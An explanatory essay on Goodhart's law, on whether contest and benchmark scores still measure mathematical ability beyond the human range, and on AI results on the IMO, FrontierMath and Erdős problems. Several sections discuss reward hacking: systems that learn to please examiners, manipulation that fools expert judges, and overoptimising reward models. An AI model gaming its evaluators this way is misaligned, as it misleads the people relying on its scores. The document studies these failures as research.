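# Measures of mathematical and scientific skill beyond the human range

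## Why a measure that works among humans may fail beyond them

Universities, employers and prize committees can rarely observe mathematical or scientific ability directly, so they rely on things that are easier to record, such as contest marks, solved open problems, referees' ratings and citation counts. AI researchers use similar measures for their systems, along with benchmark scores, which are marks on a fixed set of test questions. Among people, these measures work tolerably well. High values tend to go with the ability they are meant to measure, and when they don't, other experts can usually notice by reading the work.

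All of that experience comes from humans. When an AI system scores higher than any person ever has, on work that few or no people can judge, it is unclear whether the score still means what it did before. A fair amount of theory addresses this question, most of it under the heading of Goodhart's law, and its conclusions differ.

Suppose a company has checked, on thousands of human mathematicians, that those who score higher on its exam tend to be better researchers. It then trains an AI system to score well on the exam, or makes ten thousand variants of the system and keeps the top scorer. The resulting system scores far above every mathematician who has taken the exam. Should the company conclude that the system is a far better mathematician than all of them?

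The exam mark is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for something people care about more. Some Fields medallists also call solved open problems a proxy. The *real quality* is what the proxy stands in for, which here is research ability and in other cases might be understanding or the importance of a theorem. The company found that marks and research ability go together over the span of marks where it compared them, the *calibrated range*, which ends with its best human candidate. It doesn't know whether they still do above that, in the *superhuman range*. Training the system, or picking one variant out of ten thousand, applies *optimisation pressure*, which means the process searches for high marks by whatever route leads to them.

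So the system lies outside the calibrated range, and it got there under much stronger optimisation pressure than any human candidate faced. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilisational risk, states algebraically that a positive correlation between proxy and target in some reference population does not imply that maximising the proxy maximises the target. A proxy therefore needs to be validated under the optimisation pressure it will guide, and the company validated its exam under almost no such pressure.

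### Four Goodhart effects

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The common version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits this into four effects. In its setup, a regulator wants a high value of some goal G but cannot observe G, and so admits only cases whose metric M is above a threshold. In the exam example, G is research ability and M is the mark.

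The regressional effect needs nothing more than an inexact measure:

M = G + noise

Selecting the person with the highest exam mark selects for luck as well as ability, so the winner's ability will on average be lower than the mark suggests. Every imperfect exam has this problem, but it is fairly mild, since people with higher marks still have higher expected ability. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an early version of the scheme, denies that this is Goodhart's law and adds that the four categories leave some cases out. The first objection has some force, because under regressional Goodhart the relation between mark and ability never changes, and the winner is just an unrepresentative case.

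Causal Goodhart comes from intervening. A teacher who drills test technique changes one of the traits that used to make good students do well, so marks become less informative about the other traits. Training an AI system on exam marks is the same kind of intervention. Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. The usual example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. An AI system that had learned to please its examiners where this differs from doing good mathematics would be another example.

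The remaining type, extremal Goodhart, matters most for the superhuman range. It occurs when the relation between marks and ability changes at extreme marks, outside the range where people observed it. *New paper* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the taxonomy, illustrates this with height and basketball. Height helps at basketball, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk, and would have struggled to play. A single case like his doesn't affect the correlation between height and basketball ability in the population, so people can't detect the exception from the correlation.

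Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two routes to an extremal failure. The first, which they call model insufficiency, occurs when someone fits a simple formula that is nearly right in the observed region, typically because the higher-order terms are small there, and selection then moves to a region where those terms are large. The second is a change of regime, in which the simple formula may be exactly right in the observed region but a different process applies outside it. Their example is an anemometer that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance.

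Extremal Goodhart differs in kind from regressional Goodhart. The company can estimate a regressional shortfall, even a large one, from its human candidates and subtract it, but it can't use those candidates to estimate the correction for an extremal failure.

### A worked example

Suppose exam marks are normally distributed and are measured in standard deviations from the human average. If real quality accounts for four fifths of the variance in marks and luck for the other fifth, a person with mark M has an expected quality of 0.8M on the same scale.

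The top scorer among 1,000 people will have a mark of about 3.24 and an expected quality of about 2.6. The remaining 0.6 or so is luck. If the company could choose by quality directly, its best candidate out of 1,000 would have a quality of about 2.9. Choosing by exam therefore lowers the expected quality of its choice by roughly 0.3, which is the whole effect of regressional Goodhart here.

Now suppose that the rule is different above M = 4, and that expected quality there is

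0.8M − 0.1(M − 4)³

The extra term is zero at M = 4 and grows slowly at first, so the bent rule gradually separates from the straight one, with no visible kink.

| Exam mark M | People at or above it | Expected quality, straight rule | Expected quality, bent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.24 | 1 in 1,700 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 4.8 | 4.0 |
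| 8 | 1 in 1.6 quadrillion | 6.4 | 0 |

A system that scores 8 is either far better than any human mathematician or, on the bent rule, about as good as the average candidate. The company cannot determine which from the human data. Only one person in 31,600 scores above 4, and most of those score barely above it. Among them, the two rules' predictions differ by 0.006 on average, while individuals' real quality varies around either prediction with a standard deviation of 0.4. For that difference to reach even one standard error in a plain comparison of averages, the company would have to test about 136 million people to find some 4,300 who score above 4, then establish their real quality.

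The bend is invented, and the same data would fit a rule that bends upwards. The example shows that we don't know what happens in the superhuman range, not that there is any particular decline.

Still, a process that optimises the mark works badly under this kind of ignorance. The mathematician Terence Tao has noted that the argmax, the operation that returns the place where a function is largest, can be very unstable. An approximation may agree well with a function in typical cases but have its maximum somewhere else entirely, because of discrepancies in a few edge cases. The bent and straight rules agree about practically every human being. But on the bent rule, quality peaks at about 4.1, when the mark is about 5.6, while on the straight rule there is no peak, and the sensible policy is to push the mark as high as it will go.

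*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that this is the normal situation, because nobody can tell in advance where a measure will fail without a mathematical description of the gap between the specified objective and the intended one. That seems right for measures fitted only to human data, but it would not hold where someone can also check quality directly at the higher scores.

### Heavy and light tails

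Even with no bend, the noise in M = G + noise can cause more trouble than the worked example suggests, because the example assumed normally distributed luck. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) considers other distributions. It writes X for the error, so that M = G + X, and assumes that G and X are independent. It models optimisation as keeping only cases with M above a threshold t, then examines how the average of G among those cases changes as t rises.

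Whether stricter selection on a measure keeps raising quality depends on how fast the probability of extreme values of quality and error falls. In a normal distribution it falls so fast that, of the cases at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are also at least 5 above it. So when quality and error are both normally distributed, a very high score most likely combines high quality with a large error in its favor, and selecting for higher scores keeps raising quality.

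A heavy-tailed distribution is one whose tail falls more slowly than any exponential. Extreme values are still rare, but going from extreme to more extreme costs little extra. If the sum of two such quantities is huge, then almost certainly one of them is huge and the other ordinary. It then matters which of the two has the heavier tail. Thomas and Kwa show that if the error is heavy-tailed (strictly, subexponential, a slightly stronger property) and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, then

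E[G | M ≥ t] → E[G] as t → ∞

The average quality of the selected cases falls back to the average of the whole population. A little selection helps, more selection helps less, and in the limit selection only finds large errors. This is called catastrophic Goodhart because the outcome is as bad as no selection at all, though it can't get worse than that while quality and error are independent. By contrast, if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound as the threshold rises.

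Small mistakes in awarding partial credit on an exam would be a light-tailed error, while a bug in the grading program that occasionally gives nonsense an enormous score would be a heavy-tailed one. The bug might never show up among a few thousand human candidates, but a search over billions of answers would find it.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also traces the outcome to the tail of the error, and distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign case. When quality and error are both normally distributed and quality varies more, the average quality of the selected cases rises in proportion to the threshold, but the correlation between proxy and quality among them falls towards zero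 as the threshold rises. The worked example (with the straight rule) behaves this way, with a correlation between mark and quality of 0.89 over everybody and about 0.40 among people above M = 4. An exam may therefore stop ranking its top scorers well long before it stops picking out good mathematicians, so poor ranking at the top is weak evidence that the measure has failed altogether.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined the tails of real measures, using two openly available reward models, which developers train on human judgments to score outputs automatically. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 strings from a chat model, and also searched for strings that would get an undeserved high score. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, one was ambiguous, and the search found only small gains. These results are consistent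 with light-tailed error, although they searched only a tiny part of the space of possible strings.

In other experiments, the real quality of the outputs has first risen and then fallen as optimisation against a reward model continued. Light-tailed error that is independent of quality cannot produce a fall, so harder optimisation ought to be safe when the error is of that kind. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the fall is that the error isn't independent of the quality.

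### When the error depends on the work

Commenters on the original result had objected to the independence assumption from the start. One gave the example of an expert judging a research proposal, which a sufficiently smart expert can ordinarily do well. If the proposal contains manipulation cleverer than anything the expert has met, the usual relation between opinion and quality no longer holds at all, and there is no reason to expect the error to behave like random noise. A strong optimiser that searches for high ratings will find persuasive work whether or not it is good, and the expert's ratings were calibrated on work by people with only human powers of persuasion.

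Even a little dependence between a judge's error and the quality of the work can undo the favorable result. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which quality is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. For ordinary work, with quality between −1 and 1, the judge's error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. For very good or very bad work, outside that band, the judge makes no error. This judge is unbiased, has light-tailed errors, and is perfect on the work that matters most. A rating of 6 or more can come from work whose quality is 6 or more, which is about a one-in-a-billion event. It can also come from ordinary work with an error about three standard deviations above zero, which is over a million times more likely, so nearly all the top-rated work is ordinary. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of average quality, as the rating threshold rises, at 0. A direct calculation seems to give 1,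 the upper edge of the ordinary band, because work there needs the smallest error to get a high rating. Either way, average quality stays bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if the judge had the same noise on *all* work.

Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case, an instance of the strong law, in which large errors occur mainly where quality is close to zero. With one choice of parameters, average quality among cases scoring above a threshold m falls off like 1/m², so at m = 10 it is about a hundredth of the population average. The construction is artificial, but it might describe a judge who can be badly fooled only by empty work.

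Thomas and Kwa accept that independence fails in practice, because complicated and ambitious work probably varies more in quality and is also harder to evaluate. They also note that training a system differs from selecting among its outputs. A reader suggested averaging many evaluations, but this thins out heavy tails only if the evaluators' errors are independent, and the errors of people rating the same persuasive document mostly aren't.

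Dependence can also help, because really good work is sometimes easier to check than mediocre work. Thomas and Kwa give formal proofs as an example. The objection therefore shows that the shape of the error isn't enough to tell us whether strong optimisation will end badly. We also need to know what sort of work produces the large errors.

### The conditions for proxy failure

A separate argument does not depend on noise. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by a list of attributes, all of which people value. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. The proxy includes only some of the attributes. They prove that if an optimiser maximises such a proxy and settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum,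 the optimiser could still raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase an included one, so it would not yet have settled.

Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the objective. Total value rises for a while, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens when the objective includes any other pair of the four. A similar case in mathematics would be a system that gets credit for the number of correct theorems it produces, when mathematicians also want the theorems to be original, significant and intelligible.

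Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy drives true value arbitrarily low. The condition is that, for any given level of true value, the set of feasible states above that level is compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction either exhausts the available resources or brings true value below that level. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

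The condition is too weak because the theorem guarantees harm only if some attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough. Neth's example has two goods, x and y, neither of which can go below zero, with true value x + y and the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy is x alone. Maximising it drives y to zero and x to about 4.25, so true value ends at about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started at x = y = 3, where true value was 6, but a slight gain for someone who started at x = y = 2, where it was 4. The condition holds in both cases, but the proxy does harm only in the first. (The best attainable state, with both goods at about 3.32, has a higher true value than the state the proxy leads to.) The condition is also too strong because it excludes any measure of value that has a floor, and surely a proxy can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

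Neth proposes a replacement condition that he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute that the proxy leaves out is above its minimum today, and any state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than they were at the start. His example is a philosophy department, or any other, that maximises its publication count. Publishing many more papers may be worth a small loss of significance in each, but no number of papers makes up for losing all significance.

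This account of proxy failure is more believable but also more limited. It concerns the long run and gives no rate, so it does not show whether an optimiser of a given strength has already passed the turning point. Like the original model, it assumes that everything is a trade-off. A reader of Thomas and Kwa's post complained that the model does not allow for plain gains in efficiency. That is a serious omission in mathematics, where a good new method may give more theorems and clearer ones at the same time.

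*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also finds that a proxy can be useful up to a point. It proves, in its own model, that for any amount of information about what people want, some proxy improves on the present state if the optimiser's capabilities are constrained enough. In the same model, a sufficiently capable optimiser of an imperfect proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information.

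The remedy Neth considers most promising, of those he reviews, is to stop optimising for a measure when real quality starts to fall. This requires someone who can tell whether quality is rising or falling. Such people exist for a department's publications, but they may not exist for work in the superhuman range. Neth also defends sceptics who demand a new test of intelligence each time a machine passes the old one, because he thinks they are updating an imperfect proxy after learning how it can fail. That is reasonable, but it assumes they learned this from something other than the fact that the machine passed.

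### Three questions for any measure

These results indicate what researchers would still need to find out about a particular measure to tell whether it works beyond the human range.

1. **What was calibrated?** Somebody compared the measure with real quality, over some range and on some kind of work. In the worked example the comparison covered marks up to about 4, in people. It matters whether a system's result lies inside that range, just outside it or far outside.

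2. **What was optimised?** A system may have trained on the measure itself, on something close to it, or on something unrelated. Its makers may have reported one attempt or the best of ten thousand. The harder the process pushed on the measure, the more the tail of the error matters, and the more it matters what kind of work produces large errors.

3. **What independent check exists?** The best case is *ground truth*, a check on real quality that doesn't go through the proxy. For the correctness of a theorem a formal proof can supply it: someone writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program verifies every step, however clever or persuasive the author. For the importance of a theorem there is no such program, and the check is usually the opinion of a person or a model, which is a proxy too and has a calibrated range of its own.

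## Contest scores and later research among the ablest humans

Economists and psychologists have made the same comparison as the worked example, but with real tests instead of an invented exam. They followed thousands of high-scoring teenagers for decades to see who went on to do research. If higher scores predicted little about later research even at the top of the human range, which these studies cover, it would be hard to trust scores above it.

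### Olympiad contestants

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students under 20. Each country sends up to six contestants, who attempt six problems worth seven points each, so a perfect score is 42. Slightly fewer than half of the contestants win a gold, silver or bronze medal.

In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced the later mathematical careers of all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) between 1981 and 2000. The average score was 16, with a standard deviation of 11. Agarwal and Gaule estimated how each career outcome changes with one more point, controlling for country and year.

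| Outcome | Whole sample | Change per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics doctorate | 22% | 1 percentage point |
| Publications in mathematics | 3.3 per person | 2.6% |
| Citations | 35 per person | 4.3% |
| Talk at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 1% | 0.1 percentage points |
| Fields medal | 0.2% | 0.03 percentage points |

The two percentages in the last column are approximate. Many contestants never published any mathematics, so the regressions use the logarithm of each count plus one, and the result mixes whether people went into research with how much they produced once there. Scores were also related to output among the 1,032 contestants who took a doctorate in mathematics, for whom an extra point went with about 2.4% more publications and 4.0% more citations.

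These figures are all averages over contestants, most of whom scored far below 42. The best evidence for the top of the range comes from the 371 gold medallists. Among them, each extra point was associated with about 9% more publications, compared with roughly 3% in each of the silver and bronze groups. The gap is only about two standard errors, so it is weak evidence that points matter more at the top. The evidence that points still matter there is stronger, since the plausible range for gold medallists is about 4% to 15% per point. A sample of this size could still miss a slight bend in the relationship over the last few points.

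Scores on the harder problems are also better predictors of who earns a doctorate. Each additional point on one of the two hardest problems was associated with a 1.3 percentage point higher chance of earning one, compared with 0.9 percentage points for each additional point on one of the other four.

Agarwal and Gaule also compared medallists with other people who had doctorates in mathematics. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields medal as graduates of the ten top-ranked departments. This is probably the least precise number in the paper, because the sample includes only about ten Fields medallists (0.2%). In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang similarly argue that a science olympiad medal is a powerful early signal of scientific talent.

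### Children in the top 1%

*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) argues that differences in ability still matter at high levels, contrary to the popular view that character and luck decide everything past some threshold. Its evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which has tracked American children with very high test scores since the 1970s.

The children took the SAT, a university entrance test meant for 17- and 18-year-olds, by the age of 13. At 17, nearly all of them would have scored too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Lubinski and Benbow think the apparent threshold comes from this sort of ceiling, along with small samples, short follow-ups and outcomes too common to separate the very able from the able. By their account, the top 1% spans more than a third of the whole range of ability.

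Researchers divided over 2,300 members of the top 1% into quarters by SAT score. More than 25 years later, the top quarter was well ahead of the bottom quarter in doctorates, refereed publications, patents and high incomes, although the bottom quarter had also done far better than the general population. The researchers also reported on two groups who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in either mathematics or verbal reasoning. Of the 320 people from SMPY, 44% earned doctorates and 15% held patents. Of the 259 from a similar program at Duke University, 37% earned doctorates and 9% held patents. In the general population, under 2% earn doctorates and 1% hold patents.

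Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, partly tested whether high scorers succeed later because they get into better courses. They sorted 1,586 people from the top 1% by final degree. Among people with the same level of degree, those with higher mathematics scores at 13 were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, also reported positive findings for the early tests on a more demanding outcome, tenure at one of the top 50 American universities.

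One publication or patent is a fairly low bar for research ability, though. SMPY is good evidence that people with higher scores are more likely to do research at all, but much weaker evidence about how good their research is.

### Why the best scorer is seldom the best researcher

Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2014) describes a pattern that seems to contradict this. People who are extreme on a predictor are seldom equally extreme on what it predicts, even when the correlation is high. For example, the players with the fastest recorded tennis serves are not the best players of their time.

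Lewis shows that this can happen even if having more of a good trait never does harm. Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed. If ten people are at least 4 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, probably none of them is also 2 above it in conscientiousness. But over 400 people will be at least 3 above the mean in intelligence, and about ten of them will also be 2 above it in conscientiousness. Their total of at least 5 is higher than the 4 of someone who is 4 above the mean in intelligence and average in conscientiousness. The richest people therefore mostly come from the larger group just below the top in intelligence.

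The effect is large even for very good measures. In the worked example, where mark and quality have a correlation of 0.89, the top scorer among 1,000 people is also the best researcher only about one time in three. IMO scores are a much weaker measure, accounting for about 8% of the variation in contestants' publications and citations, a correlation of about 0.28. With a correlation that low, the chance that the top scorer is also the best researcher would be around 1 in 100 if both quantities were normally distributed, though publication counts are not.

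The essay contains an error that makes the divergence look stronger than it is. It says that with an R-square of 0.5, someone 4 standard deviations above the mean on the predictor can expect to be only 2 above it on the outcome. That is true of a correlation of 0.5, which explains a quarter of the variance. With an R-square of 0.5, the predictor explains half the variance, and the expected outcome is about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean.

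None of this conflicts with the IMO or SMPY results. Lewis says the top-rated candidate is still the best bet, because nobody knows which of the others is better. The divergence he describes is another example of regressional Goodhart.

### Range restriction

People often support the threshold view by pointing to a low correlation within some elite group. But the correlation in the worked example also fell among the top scorers, with no change in the rule, and a short formula gives the size of the fall. Write M for the score and Q for the quality, both in standard deviations from the population mean, and suppose that

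Q = rM + noise

where r is the correlation in the whole population and the noise is independent of M, with variance 1 − r². Now look only at people whose scores fall in some narrower range, and call the standard deviation of M within that group u. The part of Q that varies with M has shrunk, while the noise is as large as ever. The correlation inside the group is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For a population correlation of 0.5 and normally distributed scores, this gives the following.

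| Group | Spread of scores (u) | Correlation inside the group | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Top 10% by score | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.9 |
| Top 1% | 0.31 | 0.18 | 1.3 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 2.0 |

In every row, an extra standard deviation of score still brings half a standard deviation of quality.

The 8% figure for IMO contestants can't settle whether scores predict later research less well at the top, because the contestants have already been selected through national competitions. The gain per point among gold medallists is more informative than any correlation, because selecting people by their scores doesn't change the slope if the underlying relation is linear.

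A different distortion arises when an institution picks people on both the score and other merits. A commenter on Lewis's essay notes that if you cut off the top right corner of a scatter plot diagonally, the points in that corner appear to slope downwards, an effect known as Berkson's paradox. In the commenter's example, mathematics and verbal SAT scores are positively correlated in the population but can be negatively correlated within one school, because the school admits students with similar totals.

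Mathematics departments presumably hire in much the same way. Someone hired despite a poor contest record must have shown other strengths, so mathematicians might see no link between their colleagues' contest results and research even if the link is strong among teenagers. For the same reason, the slopes among IMO contestants with doctorates may understate how much the underlying ability matters.

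### Papers, training and careers

Every outcome in these studies is a proxy for research ability. Paper counts favor prolific authors, citations depend on the size of the field, and prize committees may favor the same quick problem-solving that the IMO tests. If contest scores and career measures both track something that differs somewhat from research ability, the correlation between them overstates how well the contest predicts research ability.

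There is some reason to doubt that contest scores predict research. Agarwal and Gaule point out that research also involves forming concepts and hypotheses. IMO problems have known solutions, and contestants must find them in a very short time without the literature or anyone's help. *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and "Genius"* quotes the mathematician Goro Shimura, who thought that such problems tended to be artificial and to need clever tricks, and that serious young mathematicians would lose nothing by ignoring the contest. Even if he is entirely right about the problems, the scores can still predict research, because people who solve tricky problems may be good at other things as well.

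Winning a medal might also help a contestant's career, regardless of talent. Medals depend only on points, and the cut-offs change every year, so researchers can compare contestants who just reached a medal with those who just missed it. The two groups went on to have similar numbers of doctorates, papers and citations. The estimated effects of a medal are imprecise but close to zero, so medals themselves are unlikely to explain much of the link between scores and later research. Training camps and the friends people make there might still contribute.

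Contestants also train for the IMO, often on past problems, and about a quarter of them had competed before. This is optimisation pressure on the measure, in the sense used earlier, and the scores remained informative under it, which counts in the contest's favor. But the pressure was mild, and a teenager who spends two years on olympiad problems presumably learns a good deal of mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule don't try to separate innate ability from practice, and they don't need to for their purposes.

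Contestants who earn the same IMO score in the same year can produce quite different amounts of research, depending on what they do afterwards. Those from low-income countries were about 15 percentage points less likely to take a doctorate in mathematics than those from rich countries with the same score, a gap equivalent to around 14 points at the IMO. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that they also produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. Possible reasons include weaker universities at home and better-paid work elsewhere.

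### Scores reached by other means

These studies make it unlikely that, among humans, higher scores stop predicting later achievement at around the level of a good mathematics student. If they did, SMPY should have found little difference within the top 1%, and the gold medallists' scores should not have predicted their later work.

Some AI systems have also reached gold-medal scores at the IMO, but it is much less clear what those scores imply. In people, an IMO score predicts success at things the IMO doesn't test, such as choosing a good problem or finding the right definition, because those abilities tend to accompany the ones it does test. Lubinski and Benbow describe human intellect as a general ability surrounded by mathematical, spatial and verbal ones, and because of the general ability, a test of one specific ability gives some information about the others. Contestants have also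 spent about the same number of years at school and can work through only so many problems before they turn 20.

Even in people, intellectual abilities are fairly loosely linked. Park (2007), in *Contrasting intellectual patterns predict creativity in the arts and sciences*, followed 2,409 people from the top 1% and found that the balance between their mathematics and verbal scores at 13 predicted the kind of creative work they later did. In a smaller SMPY group, the scores explained 10.5% of the variation in the type of creative work, and adding a test of spatial ability raised this to 18%. People with equal totals on one test can therefore differ in other abilities that matter for their work.

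An AI system may have practised on far more problems than any contestant could read. Compared with a teenager who has the same score, it might have much less of the other abilities that research takes, or more. We can't tell which from a slope estimated on 4,710 teenagers. To find out, someone would have to compare contest scores with research across AI systems.

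## Mathematics tests and task-length measures once models reach the top

Comparing contest scores with research across AI systems would test what psychologists call *construct validity*. A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure, such as intelligence or research ability, which nobody can observe directly. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, points out that a test may have construct validity in one population but not in another. His example is a dog that takes an intelligence test with an excellent record in humans. The dog scores zero, partly because it can't read, although dogs clearly have some intelligence.

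A high exam score could also lead us to overestimate an AI model, because the model may lack the other abilities that usually accompany such a score in people. Burden asks what we should make of a chess program that could beat the world champion but lose to an amateur, a question that hardly ever comes up about a person.

He also distinguishes two ways of reporting a result. Someone who tests a system on mazes can report the percentage it solved, which depends on the mazes chosen, or the size of the largest maze it reliably solves, which is a property of the system. Nearly all mathematics tests for AI report percentages.

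### The 2025 olympiad

Models have improved quickly on these tests. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that around 2021, researchers at OpenAI were elated when a model scored 55% on basic arithmetic problems, on which children aged nine to 12 had scored 60%. By 2023 that test was easy for the company's best model, which scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT.

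In July 2025 OpenAI and then Google DeepMind announced that unreleased models had each solved five of the six problems from that year's IMO, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. According to the companies, IMO coordinators marked Google DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI recruited former medallists to mark its own. Even official marks cover only the written answers, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate how the models had produced them, how much computing power they had used or whether anyone had helped.

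In the Scientific American article *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl objects that such models often write many solutions and submit the one they rate highest. She compares this to letting several students work separately and hand in only their best answer. This is the same kind of selection as picking the top scorer out of ten thousand variants, and it makes the comparison with a single teenager unfair. Five models already available to the public did much worse in a parallel test, failing to produce a single completely correct solution.

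Two other companies also had their systems write proofs in Lean. Harmonic's system proved five of the six problems and ByteDance's proved four. Lean verifies that the proofs are correct, but the systems needed days, and people had to restate the problems in a form the systems could handle.

A score of 35 is well inside the calibrated range, since students reach it in most years and some get all 42 points. So the IMO could never have shown that a model was better than every human contestant. The result is unusual because a model took the test. Kevin Buzzard, a professor at Imperial College London, recalls that when he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal, he could not help any of the research mathematicians there. His medal indicated what he might do after years of further study, and a model has no obvious equivalent of those years.

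### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs a much harder test called FrontierMath, whose most difficult part is Tier 4. Mathematicians wrote the problems for the test. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours and that the hardest take days.

When FrontierMath's Tier 4 launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six out of 48, or 13%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the news outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

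The early and late scores come from different sets of problems because many of the original problems were faulty. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives some examples from January 2026. One problem had a faulty grader, and after re-grading, Epoch credited GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 with a correct answer. Another problem had an error in its statement, as did one of the public sample problems, which several models had answered correctly as written.

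In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI said an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 43 in Tier 4. Two of those 43 are public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Excluding them leaves 41 problems, so a score of 97.6% matches 40 correct answers.

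The correction can't explain most of the rise. Even if the best model of July 2025 had wrongly lost credit for 42% of the problems because of the faults, its true score would have been 47%, less than half of Astra's.

Another worry is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and, when Epoch tested GPT-5 Pro, had access to 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems that Epoch had held back (25%) and three of the other 28 (11%), so the access doesn't seem to have helped that model. The same breakdown for Astra would be useful.

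### Sixty-eight open problems

Every Tier 4 problem has an answer that its author already knew. In the same month as Astra's result, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presented a test made up of problems without known answers. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and 652 of those in Thomas Bloom's catalogue were still open. Bloom chose 68 that he considered especially difficult and interesting. His minimum standard was that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

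*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on proving conjectures or their negations in Lean. Each model had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra proved that when pairs drawn from any n whole numbers are added, the number of different primes dividing at least one of the sums must grow faster than log n. This proof cost $247 and took 16 hours. Astra disproved the other conjecture, which was about graphs, with a counterexample.

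Astra's two successes were not luck, although a lead of two problems to none would normally mean very little. Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved the graph problem in all six of its attempts and the one about primes in all four. It also solved three more problems, bringing its total to five, but failed in at least half of its attempts on each of those three. Another 172 attempts, on 56 of the remaining problems, solved none of them. The further attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

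Astra scored 97.6% on one set of hard mathematics problems and 3% on another, the Erdős problems. Its ability to answer set questions may not have transferred to research, or the Erdős problems may simply be harder.

The Erdős problems are certainly harder for people. Epoch estimates that even the hardest FrontierMath problems take a specialist only days, whereas Bloom chose only Erdős problems that no mathematician had solved. He also left out those that AI systems had already solved. He estimates that these included three to five problems of the same calibre, among them the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The 3% therefore describes the problems left after people and AI systems had solved the easier ones.

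Erdős problems also take more work to answer because they require a complete formal proof, whereas Tier 4 problems require only a final answer. OpenAI's proof about unit distances was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical language, but a later version in Lean had 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. A model could therefore find a correct argument but run out of money while formalising it.

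A fairer test of transfer would keep the difficulty similar and change the kind of work. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, comes fairly close. Contributors drew the problems from their own research and had already solved them with short, unpublished proofs. The AI systems had to write full proofs in ordinary language for expert referees. In the second round, whose results Nature reported in June 2026, seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. This figure is lenient because it combines the results of all four competing systems, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only produce final answers.

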